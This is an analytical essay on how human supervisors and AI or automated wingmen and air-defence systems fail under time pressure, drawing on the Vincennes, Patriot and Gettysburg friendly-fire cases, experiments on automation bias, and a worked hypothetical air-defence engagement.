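After a training flight, fighter pilots spend hours working out what happened and why. A human wingman can explain that he turned early because he thought he saw a missile. Pilots may have dozens of questions about what an uncrewed wingman did, with only its data to answer them.

Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that MIT runs for the US government, has built an AI assistant called ARCADE that pilots can question much as they would a wingman. It takes in the mission plans and flight data. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, says pilots could find the same answers in the raw data, but it would take them much longer. The laboratory delivered a prototype to the Experimental Operations Unit in early July 2026 and will revise it based on the airmen's comments.

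The project grew out of research with an MQ-9 unit on how debriefs help crews build relationships and work together. A good debrief should help a pilot predict what an uncrewed wingman will do next time, so the pilot could leave it alone for longer. This would increase the wingman's neglect time in the formula without any change to its software.

A wrong explanation could do the opposite. Language models sometimes invent things, and Andrew Heier, who leads the project, admits that ARCADE has problems with both invention and bias. Commercial models also don't use the language of Air Force pilots. An invented reason for a turn might sound more convincing than the true one, especially if the true one is a pattern in a neural network that is hard to put into words.

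Pilots could check some answers by replaying the flight in a simulator. If ARCADE reports that the wingman turned because of a missile warning, engineers can rerun the same software without the warning. If the wingman still turns, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. This would take too long to do for every question, but it would be worth doing for any answer that was about to change the squadron's tactics.

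The recordings should also show when each wingman needed a decision, how long the pilot took to give it and what he was doing in the meantime. With enough flights, the Air Force could use real times instead of invented ones to estimate how many wingmen a pilot can handle. It hasn't published any of these times from the 2026 trials.

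## How human–machine teams fail when time is short

A fighter pilot with eight wingmen may run out of time because too many of them need an answer at once. But a team can also fail when a well-trained person is in charge of one machine and has only one decision to make. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of failure, and the differences matter because fixing one can cause another.

### Six kinds of failure

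If a pilot's AI wingman labels contacts and recommends shots, automation bias might lead him to fire although his own radar shows something odd, or to overlook a threat that the software didn't flag. Following the advice saves him from weighing the evidence himself, and with four seconds left he may not have time for anything else. Wood and colleagues mention a related worry, action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. It would make advice to fire easier to follow than advice to hold fire.

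Complacency means an operator stops checking the software's recommendations because they have been right for weeks. This is partly reasonable. If the software makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations and each check takes ten seconds, he does nearly three hours of checking for each mistake he could catch. When he gets busy, he will probably drop the checks first, since skipping one almost never has a visible result.

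A person can also lose track of the situation while trying hard to pay attention. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps, a task he based on the work of wartime radar operators. Within the first half hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. A long, quiet patrol that ends in a ten-second emergency is therefore a bad arrangement for a human supervisor, who has to rebuild his picture of the situation just when he needs to use it.

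In mode confusion, the pilot knows what the machine can do but is wrong about its current setting. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic one, as John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on it, explains in a 2017 essay for the Washington think tank CNAS. A pilot who thinks his machine wingman is waiting for approval to fire won't hurry to stop it. The display may show the true mode, but he has no reason to check it until something surprises him, and by then the wingman may have fired its missile.

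Late takeover happens when the pilot realises he has to step in, but too late for it to help. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that people took about 2 to 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when nothing was urgent. In an emergency, people grab the controls sooner, but they still have to work out how fast they are going and what the software was trying to do.

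Distrust is the opposite problem. After enough false alarms, the pilot ignores the software even when it is right. Time pressure makes this worse too, because the pilot can dismiss a warning in a second but may need thirty to investigate it. Telling pilots to be more sceptical may therefore reduce automation bias but increase distrust, unless they also learn which advice to doubt.

### When a veto is only nominal

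Whether a human on the loop can really stop the machine is partly a matter of arithmetic.

In one scenario, a large crewed aircraft carries small interceptors to defend against incoming missiles. Its sensors detect an object 9 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres per second. An interceptor has to launch before the object is within 4.5 kilometres, which leaves five seconds. A crew member needs three seconds to notice the alert, four to understand that the object may be a friendly aircraft's missile heading elsewhere, and one to press the switch. He is nominally on the loop, but the interceptor launches three seconds before he can act.

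A longer veto window doesn't guarantee that the human will stop a bad launch, because he also has to notice the problem and judge it correctly. If he notices 90% of bad launches, judges 80% of those correctly, and vetoes 70% of the correctly judged ones in time, he stops only about half of all bad launches (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7).

Suppose a crew member can't judge an alert within five seconds, and 95 of 100 alerts are real missiles. If he is in the loop, the machine needs his approval within that time, so it launches no interceptors and all 95 missiles get through. If he is on the loop, the machine launches unless he vetoes it, so it fires at all 100 alerts, including the five false alarms. Most commanders would sensibly choose the second arrangement for last-second defence, but they shouldn't count on the crew member to prevent the five mistaken launches.

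Testers could find out whether supervisors can veto a machine's action in time by measuring their response times without warning, preferably late in a long shift. They should compare the slower responses, not just the average, with the time available. If a supervisor takes eight seconds on average and has eight seconds to act, the veto will come too late roughly half the time.

### Ways to gain time and what they cost

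The supervisor can do some of the thinking before the window opens. If he has already confirmed that there are no friendly missiles or aircraft in that direction, he doesn't need the four seconds for working that out. He only has to notice any change and press the switch, which takes four seconds and fits within the window. But his earlier judgement goes out of date, because a friendly jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in two minutes.

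Narrower permissions for the machine reduce the number of mistakes the operator has to catch. For example, the interceptors might be allowed to launch only at objects moving faster than 700 metres per second, which would exclude nearly every aircraft. But the limit would also exclude slow cruise missiles, and an enemy who worked it out would send those.

An air force can also build in a delay. If the software waited three more seconds for a veto, the incoming missile would get 2.7 kilometres closer, well inside the distance at which the interceptor has to launch. The delay is feasible only if the sensors detect the missile at 11.7 kilometres instead of 9, or if the interceptor can launch later. Better equipment can therefore turn a nominal veto into one that a person has time to use, if the air force gives the extra seconds to that person and doesn't use them for a longer list of targets.

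Default refusal, under which the weapon does not fire unless a person approves, is the safest choice when a mistaken shot would be worse than a missed one, as on a peacetime patrol. But an enemy can then keep the weapon from firing just by jamming the link or flooding the crew with alerts.

### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a new system that combined radar, computers and weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what its crew remembered and found that Aegis had worked properly.

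The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. An operator had an electronic query pointed at the airfield and selected the airliner on his screen, but for almost 90 seconds the equipment kept accepting replies from the airfield instead of following the aircraft. He received a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14.

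From then on, several people in the ship's dark, noisy combat centre interpreted new information to fit what they already believed. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the sailor who passed on tracking information began to report that it was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing.

| | What crew members reported or recalled | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
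| Identification code | Military, linked to F-14s | Civil code throughout |
| Height near the time of firing | About 7,800 feet and descending | More than 12,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |

Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they expect. The investigators also thought the crewman might have confused height with distance. The 7,800-foot figure seems to come from after the missiles hit, when the airliner was falling, though some of the crew remembered it as the airliner's height when they fired.

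The captain's senior air-defence adviser had the aircraft's correct height on a console in front of him but didn't look, because he trusted the people making the reports. The captain, who was mostly watching the gunboats, trusted the adviser. The captain had known about the aircraft for just under four minutes, but General George Crist, the regional commander, estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

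The crew would have done better to believe the machine, so this wasn't automation bias. The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system. But he had put himself on the loop, supervising his crew as an operator might supervise a machine. Under a practice called command by negation, his subordinates acted on their own judgement unless he objected. He had no time to discover their mistake, so he could hardly object to it.

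The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked. Crowe has a point, since Aegis couldn't identify an aircraft's type and a correct altitude wouldn't have proved that this one was an airliner. But Crist's view seems more convincing, because the investigation called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft means no harm.

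The captain also tried delaying, one of the usual remedies. His adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but he waited until 10 because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. At 380 knots, that gained him about 95 seconds. The new information he received in that time was wrong, so the delay made him more confident in a mistake. The large screens he watched couldn't show height as it changed, so Crowe recommended looking for a way to show simply whether a contact was climbing or descending.

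### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The US Army also recorded an incident in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, though nobody was hurt.

Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, the crew that shot down the Tornado fired because its system gave it wrong information. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system displayed the returning Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, they sent an electronic query, received no reply and fired in self-defence. Every criterion was met, and the crew followed its rules of engagement.

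Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, lists the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and Patriot's broad criteria for such missiles among the causes. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working. The battery was also in what the British inquiry called autonomous mode, which meant that it was working without its normal communications equipment, not that it chose its own targets. The battery's crew therefore had fewer ways to find out that the symbol was wrong.

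The crew did check for a transponder reply, but how strongly a missing reply points to a missile depends on figures that a crew can't work out in seconds. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every real anti-radiation missile, and the system mislabels one aircraft in 100. Ten aircraft then carry the missile symbol for every real missile. If one transponder in 100 has failed, an average of only 0.1 of those ten aircraft will be silent, so a contact that has the missile symbol and doesn't reply is a missile about 91% of the time. If one in ten has failed, the figure drops to 50%. Whether silence justifies a shot can therefore change from day to day, and the crew needs to know how well the transponders are working to judge it.

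The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's friendly-fire rate in the war at 18% of its engagements. If two incidents made up 18%, there were only about 11 engagements, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Even 2% would be worrying for a weapon that operates near friendly aircraft every day.

Training contributed to Patriot's friendly fire problems. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a bigger part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. That would help only if they also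 had the skills, the data and the time, because an operator in the loop who approves every symbol on the screen adds very little.

### The Gettysburg in 2024

A more recent inquiry found that the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, didn't know its equipment had failed. In December 2024 the ship shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both jets were coming in to land on their carrier, and the ship had identified the first as an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis in Yemen. The downed jet's crew ejected and survived.

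Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes weeks of failures in the ship's identification equipment and in Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. On the night of the shootdown, the network was down for about three hours. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and they had an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch hadn't been told about the fault in the identification equipment. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group.

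The investigators mostly blamed the Gettysburg's captain, but also over-reliance on the ship's technology, among other things. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Navy had judged the captain of the Vincennes much more kindly, although he had correct data available and the Gettysburg's equipment was faulty. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people who might have spoken up didn't do so firmly enough.

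The case also includes a nominal veto. The ship fired its two missiles within about a minute. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", and staff in the carrier group soon suspected friendly fire. But the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. By then an order could have prevented only a shot at a third jet, which the crew had already targeted but did not fire at.

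### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

The war with Iran has added at least two incidents, and official explanations of both still give little detail. Just after seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported Congressional Research Service figures that also list the jets as friendly-fire losses.

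Press reports summarised in The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) blame a Kuwaiti fighter, although "air defences" suggests missiles on the ground. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, treats those reports as uncorroborated. He also reports that Iranian pilots claimed on television to have caused the confusion by flying F-5s into Kuwait. This is possible, but they had an obvious reason to claim it.

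New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* links the losses to the Patriot shootings and military AI. No official finding on the cause appears to be public, so the incident isn't yet evidence about AI. If a fighter pilot fired all the shots, the incident may resemble the 1994 Black Hawk case more than the Patriot shootings.

In the second incident, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot ejected and was rescued. In a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that Iran's armed forces blamed another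 American F-16, while an Iranian news agency gave a different account. CENTCOM hasn't said what the other aircraft was, what its crew saw or whether software identified the target, and a full investigation is under way.

### Experiments on bad advice

Inquiries show how failures happen but not how often, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew catches a mistake. Experiments can measure failure rates, but usually in people who have never worked in a cockpit or a combat centre.

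In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave more than 500 people simulated control of an armed drone. Participants saw pictures of possible targets, each for less than a second, with symbols marking each target as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one picture again without its symbol, said whether it showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their minds.

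When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their answer about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the robot's input to about 50% after it. Making the robot physically present had no effect, and making it more humanlike had only a modest one.

The effect is large, but the participants had sensible reasons to change their answers. They were unsure of what they had seen, they couldn't look again, and a robot might well have a better memory for pictures. Changing an answer is the right choice if the adviser is right more often, but the participants made the mistake of assuming this without evidence. A pilot can usually check another source, such as a second sensor or a controller, so the experiment best represents the last seconds before a shot, when the pilot has no time to do so.

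In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to air combat, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants received advice from either a person or an AI and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and people's self-confidence also affected how much they relied on the advice.

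The study had a large sample, and its result suggests that a short course, such as a two-day introduction to AI, might lead a sceptical pilot to trust AI too much. The study doesn't establish this, because it compared people with different backgrounds rather than testing the same people before and after training.

A 2025 trial with doctors suggests that professional skill and some AI training aren't enough to prevent automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. These doctors had far longer to think than a pilot would, so lack of time can't fully explain automation bias.

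### How far ordinary people can stand in for crews

Two older simulator studies allow a rough comparison of students and pilots. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a monitoring task, some with an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3%. In a more realistic cockpit simulation, 25 airline pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation didn't report (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998).

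The pilots also received a false warning of an engine fire, which the other instruments contradicted. All those who received it shut the engine down, and about two thirds remembered seeing further signs of fire that hadn't been there. The crew of the Vincennes similarly remembered a descent that hadn't happened.

The figures make it hard to argue that only beginners are prone to automation bias, though they don't show that pilots are worse than students, because the two tasks were different. Experiments with ordinary participants can probably show that an effect exists and which way it goes. They are a poor guide to its size in trained crews, who know their equipment, answer to superiors and have lives at stake. Those differences could make the effect larger or smaller. A sailor may know that the altitude display is reliable and still believe a colleague over it.

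### DARPA's measurements of trust

DARPA has tried to measure how much pilots trust an aircraft during flight. As part of its Air Combat Evolution programme, researchers at the University of Iowa fitted an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer, with sensors that recorded a pilot's physical responses. The pilot in the back seat worked on a battle-management task while the aircraft manoeuvred. A pilot who kept looking up to check on the aircraft presumably trusted it less than one who kept working.

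In the early flights that DARPA described in 2021, a safety pilot in the front seat flew the jet by following the software's commands, so the person behind him felt as though an AI were in control. This was a sensible way to begin because the researchers could study a pilot's reactions before trusting the software with the aircraft. DARPA did not report any trust scores in its announcement.

Measuring where a pilot looks is better than asking him afterwards whether he trusted the software, because it shows what he did at the time. But it doesn't show whether he was right, since a pilot who never looks up from his task may be relying sensibly on excellent software or complacently on bad software. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the quality of the software and see whether his checking changed with it. The flights also involved no enemy, and a pilot might trust a machine to turn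 the aircraft long before he trusted it to fire a weapon.

### Displays and training that help

Some display changes have experimental support. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots deal with simulated ice on the aircraft. One kind of display showed where the ice was, and another gave commands for responding to it. Accurate information of either kind helped. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially when the display gave commands.

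That favours showing a pilot the evidence, such as "no reply, climbing, 380 knots", rather than the word "hostile". But evidence takes longer to interpret, so although it is probably better when the pilot has half a minute, a command or an automatic recovery is better when there are only two seconds to avoid the ground.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested another change with 30 flight instructors who used a decision aid. Some were told only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group had fewer stalls and was better at abandoning a response that wasn't working. However, an enemy who fooled the software could make such a display misleading.

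Training has a more mixed record. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that teaching people about automation bias reduced how often they followed an automated aid's wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events the aid failed to report. Adding a second person reduced neither error. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some trainees experience the aid failing during practice instead of only telling them it could. Those trainees checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though a few still followed a wrong diagnosis.

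The armed forces have made larger changes without publishing comparable results. The Army changed Patriot's hardware, software and tactics after 2003. The War Zone reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software since the Gettysburg incident and has begun 15 training initiatives. The Navy also found that the fault in the identification equipment affected other ships. The fault is worth fixing whether or not the repair changes crews' trust in automation. But equipment will fail again, and a crew can allow for a missing reply only if the display shows that the query system is broken.

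## One hypothetical engagement worked through

People and machines make half a dozen decisions before anyone fires, though inquiries into friendly fire concentrate on the shot. We can use a hypothetical engagement to go through those decisions in order and work out who should make each one.

Suppose two countries have been at war for a week. A radar aircraft directs friendly fighters while circling near an air route that airlines still use. Two crewed fighters and four uncrewed wingmen guard the radar aircraft. Four unknown aircraft then appear, flying towards it in formation. A controller aboard the radar aircraft may declare contacts hostile, and may give permission to fire only at those he has declared hostile. The flight lead, in one of the fighters, commands the wingmen.

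Malandrino (2026), in *To Counter China, America’s Next CCA Needs a Different Mission*, estimates that guarding radar planes and tankers in a war with China could take 400 American fighters, about a third of those he expects the Air Force to send. He wants uncrewed wingmen to take over the job.

### The patrol and its timetable

Every number in this list is an assumption:

- The radar aircraft has 20 people aboard and detects the contacts at 400 kilometres. It circles in one place, but can fly away at 200 metres per second.
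- The contacts fly straight towards it at 300 metres per second. Their missiles can catch it from 200 kilometres, even if it turns away at launch.
- The wingmen patrol 100 kilometres in front of it and fly at 250 metres per second. Each carries two missiles, which average 900 metres per second and can reach an approaching target from 60 kilometres.
- The air route passes 20 kilometres from the radar aircraft.
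- The controller needs 15 seconds to approve a shot he is expecting and 75 seconds to investigate a surprise.

Some of these assumptions are based on published work. CNAS's *Eyes in the Sky* (2026) gives radar aircraft a range of several hundred miles and warns that Chinese fighters could shoot them down from well over 100 miles. Malandrino expects the first CCAs to carry two missiles. The controller's response times are guesses, and much of what follows depends on them.

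The contacts take 11 minutes and 7 seconds to get from 400 to 200 kilometres. A wingman's missile takes up to 50 seconds to arrive, during which the contacts fly another 15 kilometres. The planners add a 5-kilometre margin and set the firing deadline at 220 kilometres, which the contacts reach ten minutes after detection.

If the flight lead sends the wingmen forward at 4:00, they come within range at about 9:05 and have 55 seconds to fire. If he waits until 6:00, they come within range just as the deadline passes. Each minute of waiting therefore shortens the firing time by about 27 seconds.

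### Four tests for each decision

1. Is the decision window shorter than a person's response?
2. Is the information good enough for the software?
3. Can someone undo an error?
4. Does the choice need human authority?

If a decision needs human authority and there is time, a person makes it. If there isn't time, the machine can act within limits that a person set beforehand, provided its information is good. The machine can also make decisions that don't need human authority, even on weaker information if an error would be easy to undo.

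| Time | Decision | Too fast for a person? | Information good enough? | Can someone undo it? | Needs human authority? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0:00 | Combine sensor reports into tracks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Machine |
| From 0:30 | Move wingmen within their patrol area for a better view | No | Yes | Yes | Only to set the area | Machine within limits |
| By 3:30 | Declare the contacts hostile | No | Not by itself | Until someone fires | Yes | Person (controller) |
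| 4:00 | Commit the wingmen | No | Partly | Mostly, at a cost in fuel | Yes | Person (flight lead) |
| 4:00 to 9:05 | Match wingmen to contacts | No | Yes | Until launch | No | Machine |
| 9:05 to 10:00 | Fire | No, if the controller expects it | No | No | Yes | Person (controller) |
| Any time | Evade a missile aimed at a wingman | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Machine |
| Any time | Shoot down a missile aimed at the radar aircraft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Machine within limits |
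| 12:00 | Withdraw | No | Partly | Usually | Yes | Person (flight lead) |

Three of the decisions assigned to people match existing military practice. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists identification, commitment and engagement as authorities that an air-defence commander holds and can delegate to regional or sector commanders.

Shooting down an incoming missile is the most contentious entry, because the machine uses a weapon without waiting for anyone. Suppose a wingman sees the missile at 24 kilometres, has to fire by 12 kilometres and closes with it at 1,200 metres per second. That leaves ten seconds, less than the controller's 15 seconds. However, the information for identifying the target is unusually good, because no airliner flies anywhere near that fast.

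American policy has become more open to this arrangement. In 2012 the Department of Defense exempted supervised weapons from senior review if they were carried by the crewed aircraft they defended. The 2023 directive extended the exemption to "networked defense", so a wingman protecting the radar aircraft would probably qualify.

A Pentagon official gave a stricter account in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official cited the directive, but the directive doesn't require approval for each shot. The statement therefore fits this case only if switching on the defence beforehand counts as being in the loop.

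### If everything works

By 3:30 the controller has seen that the contacts' radar emissions match an enemy fighter's, that none answers the electronic query and that no civil flight plan matches them. He declares them hostile, and the flight lead commits the wingmen at 4:00. The software assigns two missiles to each contact. The controller approves the shots at 9:20, and the missiles arrive about 43 seconds later.

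Suppose they destroy two contacts and the other two turn back. The wingmen have no missiles left, so at 12:00 the flight lead sends them home. The radar aircraft also moves back, and the fighters it was directing lose its help until a new escort arrives.

Australia has tested the central part of this sequence with real aircraft. In a trial announced in December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with a live missile while working as wingman to an E-7A radar aircraft, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) reports that a crewed F/A-18F supplied the targeting data. Air Data News' *Australia’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat conducts first autonomous air-to-air missile shot* adds that an operator aboard the E-7A had authority to engage.

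The trial is good evidence that a wingman can carry out a shot while a person on another aircraft decides whether to take it. It provides little evidence about identification, because nobody had to determine whether the target was an airliner. FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports four human commands. At that rate, four wingmen would need 16. Assuming each command took 15 seconds, they would take four of the ten minutes before the firing deadline.

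### Changing one thing at a time

Most of the assignments hold when a single circumstance changes. Firing is the one that moves most often.

| Change | Assignment that moves | New assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming cuts the wingmen's link at 9:00 | Firing | Machine within limits if the controller has already approved the targets; otherwise nobody fires |
| Eight decoys join the four contacts | Matching wingmen to contacts | Machine within limits, because a person has to cap the number of missiles |
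| One contact may be an airliner | Firing | None of the three works |
| A missile is already in flight | None | All hold |
| The opponent has removed its human checks | Firing | Machine within limits, because the controller approves earlier |

If the link fails at 9:00, just before the wingmen come within range, nobody can give them permission to fire. The 2012 directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous systems on armed uncrewed aircraft that had lost communications from engaging targets an authorised person hadn't already selected. The 2023 text omits that rule, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still limits such weapons to targets an operator has selected.

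The controller could prepare for this by approving the shots at 8:50. The approval would expire at 10:00, or sooner for any contact that leaves the formation. Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields is a partial precedent. Just Security describes drones that could continue towards targets their operators had selected after losing the radio signal. But a parked bomber stays where the operator last saw it, so approval to attack one remains sound for longer than approval to attack a fighter in flight.

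The wingmen can still evade missiles and move within their patrol area without a link. They can also combine their own sensor readings into tracks, but the tracks will be worse. CNAS expects CCA radars to be less capable than fighter radars, which already see much less than a radar aircraft does. It becomes more doubtful whether the wingmen should shoot down incoming missiles, because nobody can now stop a mistaken launch.

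Decoys affect the supply of missiles more than the permission to fire. Suppose eight decoys look exactly like the four real aircraft. The wingmen have enough missiles to fire two at each of four contacts, and on average only 1.3 of those four will be real. Software can still match missiles to contacts, but somebody has to decide how many to fire at targets that are probably fake. The controller might let two wingmen fire and tell the other two to save their missiles. An error here mostly wastes missiles, since nobody is aboard a decoy.

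If the enemy has already launched at the radar aircraft from 200 kilometres, a missile averaging 1,000 metres per second (another assumption) would need 250 seconds to catch the aircraft as it flies away at 200 metres per second. In those four minutes, the controller can check that no friendly missiles are in the area and set the limits within which the wingmen may shoot. A wingman in the missile's path still has only ten seconds, so the machine has to fire on its own. Malandrino presents this kind of missile defence as something to explore with future CCAs, and the current prototypes may not be able to do it.

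A faster opponent makes less difference to the attack on the radar aircraft than one might expect, because the contacts can't fire usefully until they close to 200 kilometres, and the patrol's timetable already assumes that they fire immediately at that point. The wingmen are at a greater disadvantage. If both sides come within range of each other at 9:05 and the controller takes 15 seconds to approve firing, the enemy's missiles get a 15-second head start.

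The controller can remove that delay by approving the shots at 8:50. His decision then relies on slightly older information, which is acceptable here because he identified the contacts more than five minutes earlier. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) favours arrangements like this, where a person commands and the machine has authority over local execution, because direct control during the fight gives up the machine's speed. Approving early works less well when important information arrives at the last moment.

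An opponent without human checks is a realistic possibility. According to Just Security, Russia has deployed an attack drone, the V2U, that can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator. This is very different from a fighter attacking a radar aircraft, but it shows that some militaries may accept the risk of operating without human checks. Such an opponent would also be easier to provoke into wasting missiles on decoys.

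### When one contact may be an airliner

Now suppose that a wingman's sensor can measure a contact's size only within 60 kilometres. At 9:05 it shows that one of the four is much larger than a fighter. It could be a bomber, or it could be an airliner with a broken transponder, which the controller wrongly grouped with the fighters. The controller needs 90 seconds, 75 to investigate and 15 to approve a shot, but the firing deadline is 55 seconds away. The software can't tell which it is either, because bombers and airliners are both large.

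The patrol could fire anyway. If there is a 20% chance that the contact is an airliner with 180 people aboard, and a shot is certain to hit, firing would kill 36 people on average, not counting a bomber's crew. If an attacker left alone has a 50% chance of destroying the radar aircraft and killing the 20 people aboard, holding fire would lead to an average of 0.8 × 0.5 × 20, or eight, deaths. On these figures, firing leads to fewer expected deaths only if the chance that the contact is an airliner is below about 5%.

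The loss of the radar aircraft might also leave dozens of fighters without warning of an attack. If the commander considers its loss as bad as 200 deaths instead of 20, firing is better as long as the chance of an airliner is below 36%, and the patrol should shoot. Better software wouldn't remove this choice, because it depends on how much the commander values the radar aircraft. Shooting only at the three smaller contacts might not avoid the problem, because if all four are close together, a missile could home in on the largest.

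If the patrol holds fire, the controller finishes his investigation at 10:20 and can approve a shot by 10:35, when the contacts are about 210 kilometres away. The contacts will be able to launch 32 seconds later, before a missile fired from 60 kilometres could arrive. The patrol must therefore accept that the other side may shoot first, and rely on the wingmen to stop its missile. The Department of Defense doesn't expect its forces to hold fire whenever there is doubt. Its directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, and expressly not as "never engaging targets".

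Retreating works better than either. If the radar aircraft turns away at 9:05, the contacts gain on it by only 100 metres per second instead of 300. This moves the firing deadline from 10:00 to about 13:30, ignoring the time a large aircraft takes to turn, and leaves ample time for the 90-second check. The wingmen would also have to fall back to avoid flying into the contacts while waiting.

Turning away at an angle could also help identify the other aircraft, because an attacker would have to change course to follow, while an airliner would probably stay on its route.

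The radar aircraft loses fairly little by retreating once, since it moves back 18 kilometres during the check and can then return. But an enemy who noticed the pattern could send a large aircraft along the air route every few hours and drive it off each time. Retreat is also much less attractive while friendly fighters are mid-attack and depend on the radar aircraft's warnings.

Earlier positioning could prevent the dilemma. If the wingmen patrolled 30 kilometres further forward, one would get close enough to measure the large contact about 55 seconds sooner. The controller would then have about 109 seconds before the deadline and could finish his check. Sending one wingman ahead at 2:00 instead of 4:00 would gain the same time. That decision is easy to reverse, so the flight lead could let the software make it whenever contacts appear near the air route.

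The planners could also move the radar aircraft farther from the route. When the route passes 20 kilometres to one side, an airliner 300 kilometres away is flying within about 4 degrees of the course an attacker would take. If the radar aircraft circled 150 kilometres from the route, the difference would be about 27 degrees, and even a simple program could tell the two courses apart minutes before anyone had to fire.

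Planners can't always choose the best position. CNAS notes that jamming may force radar aircraft closer to the aircraft they control, where they are easier to shoot down. One of its suggestions is to enter dangerous airspace only intermittently, in time with friendly attacks. That would also reduce the time in which the controller might confuse an airliner with an attacker, though it wouldn't help if an airliner appeared during one of those attacks.

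### What the exercise cannot show

This vignette only shows what follows from its assumptions, and small changes to them would alter the result. If investigating a surprise took 35 seconds instead of 75, the controller could check the large contact and approve a shot with five seconds to spare. If approving an expected shot took a minute, he would miss the deadline even if no airliner were present. The vignette therefore can't show how often a patrol would face the dilemma, or how often the controller would identify the contact correctly if he had time.

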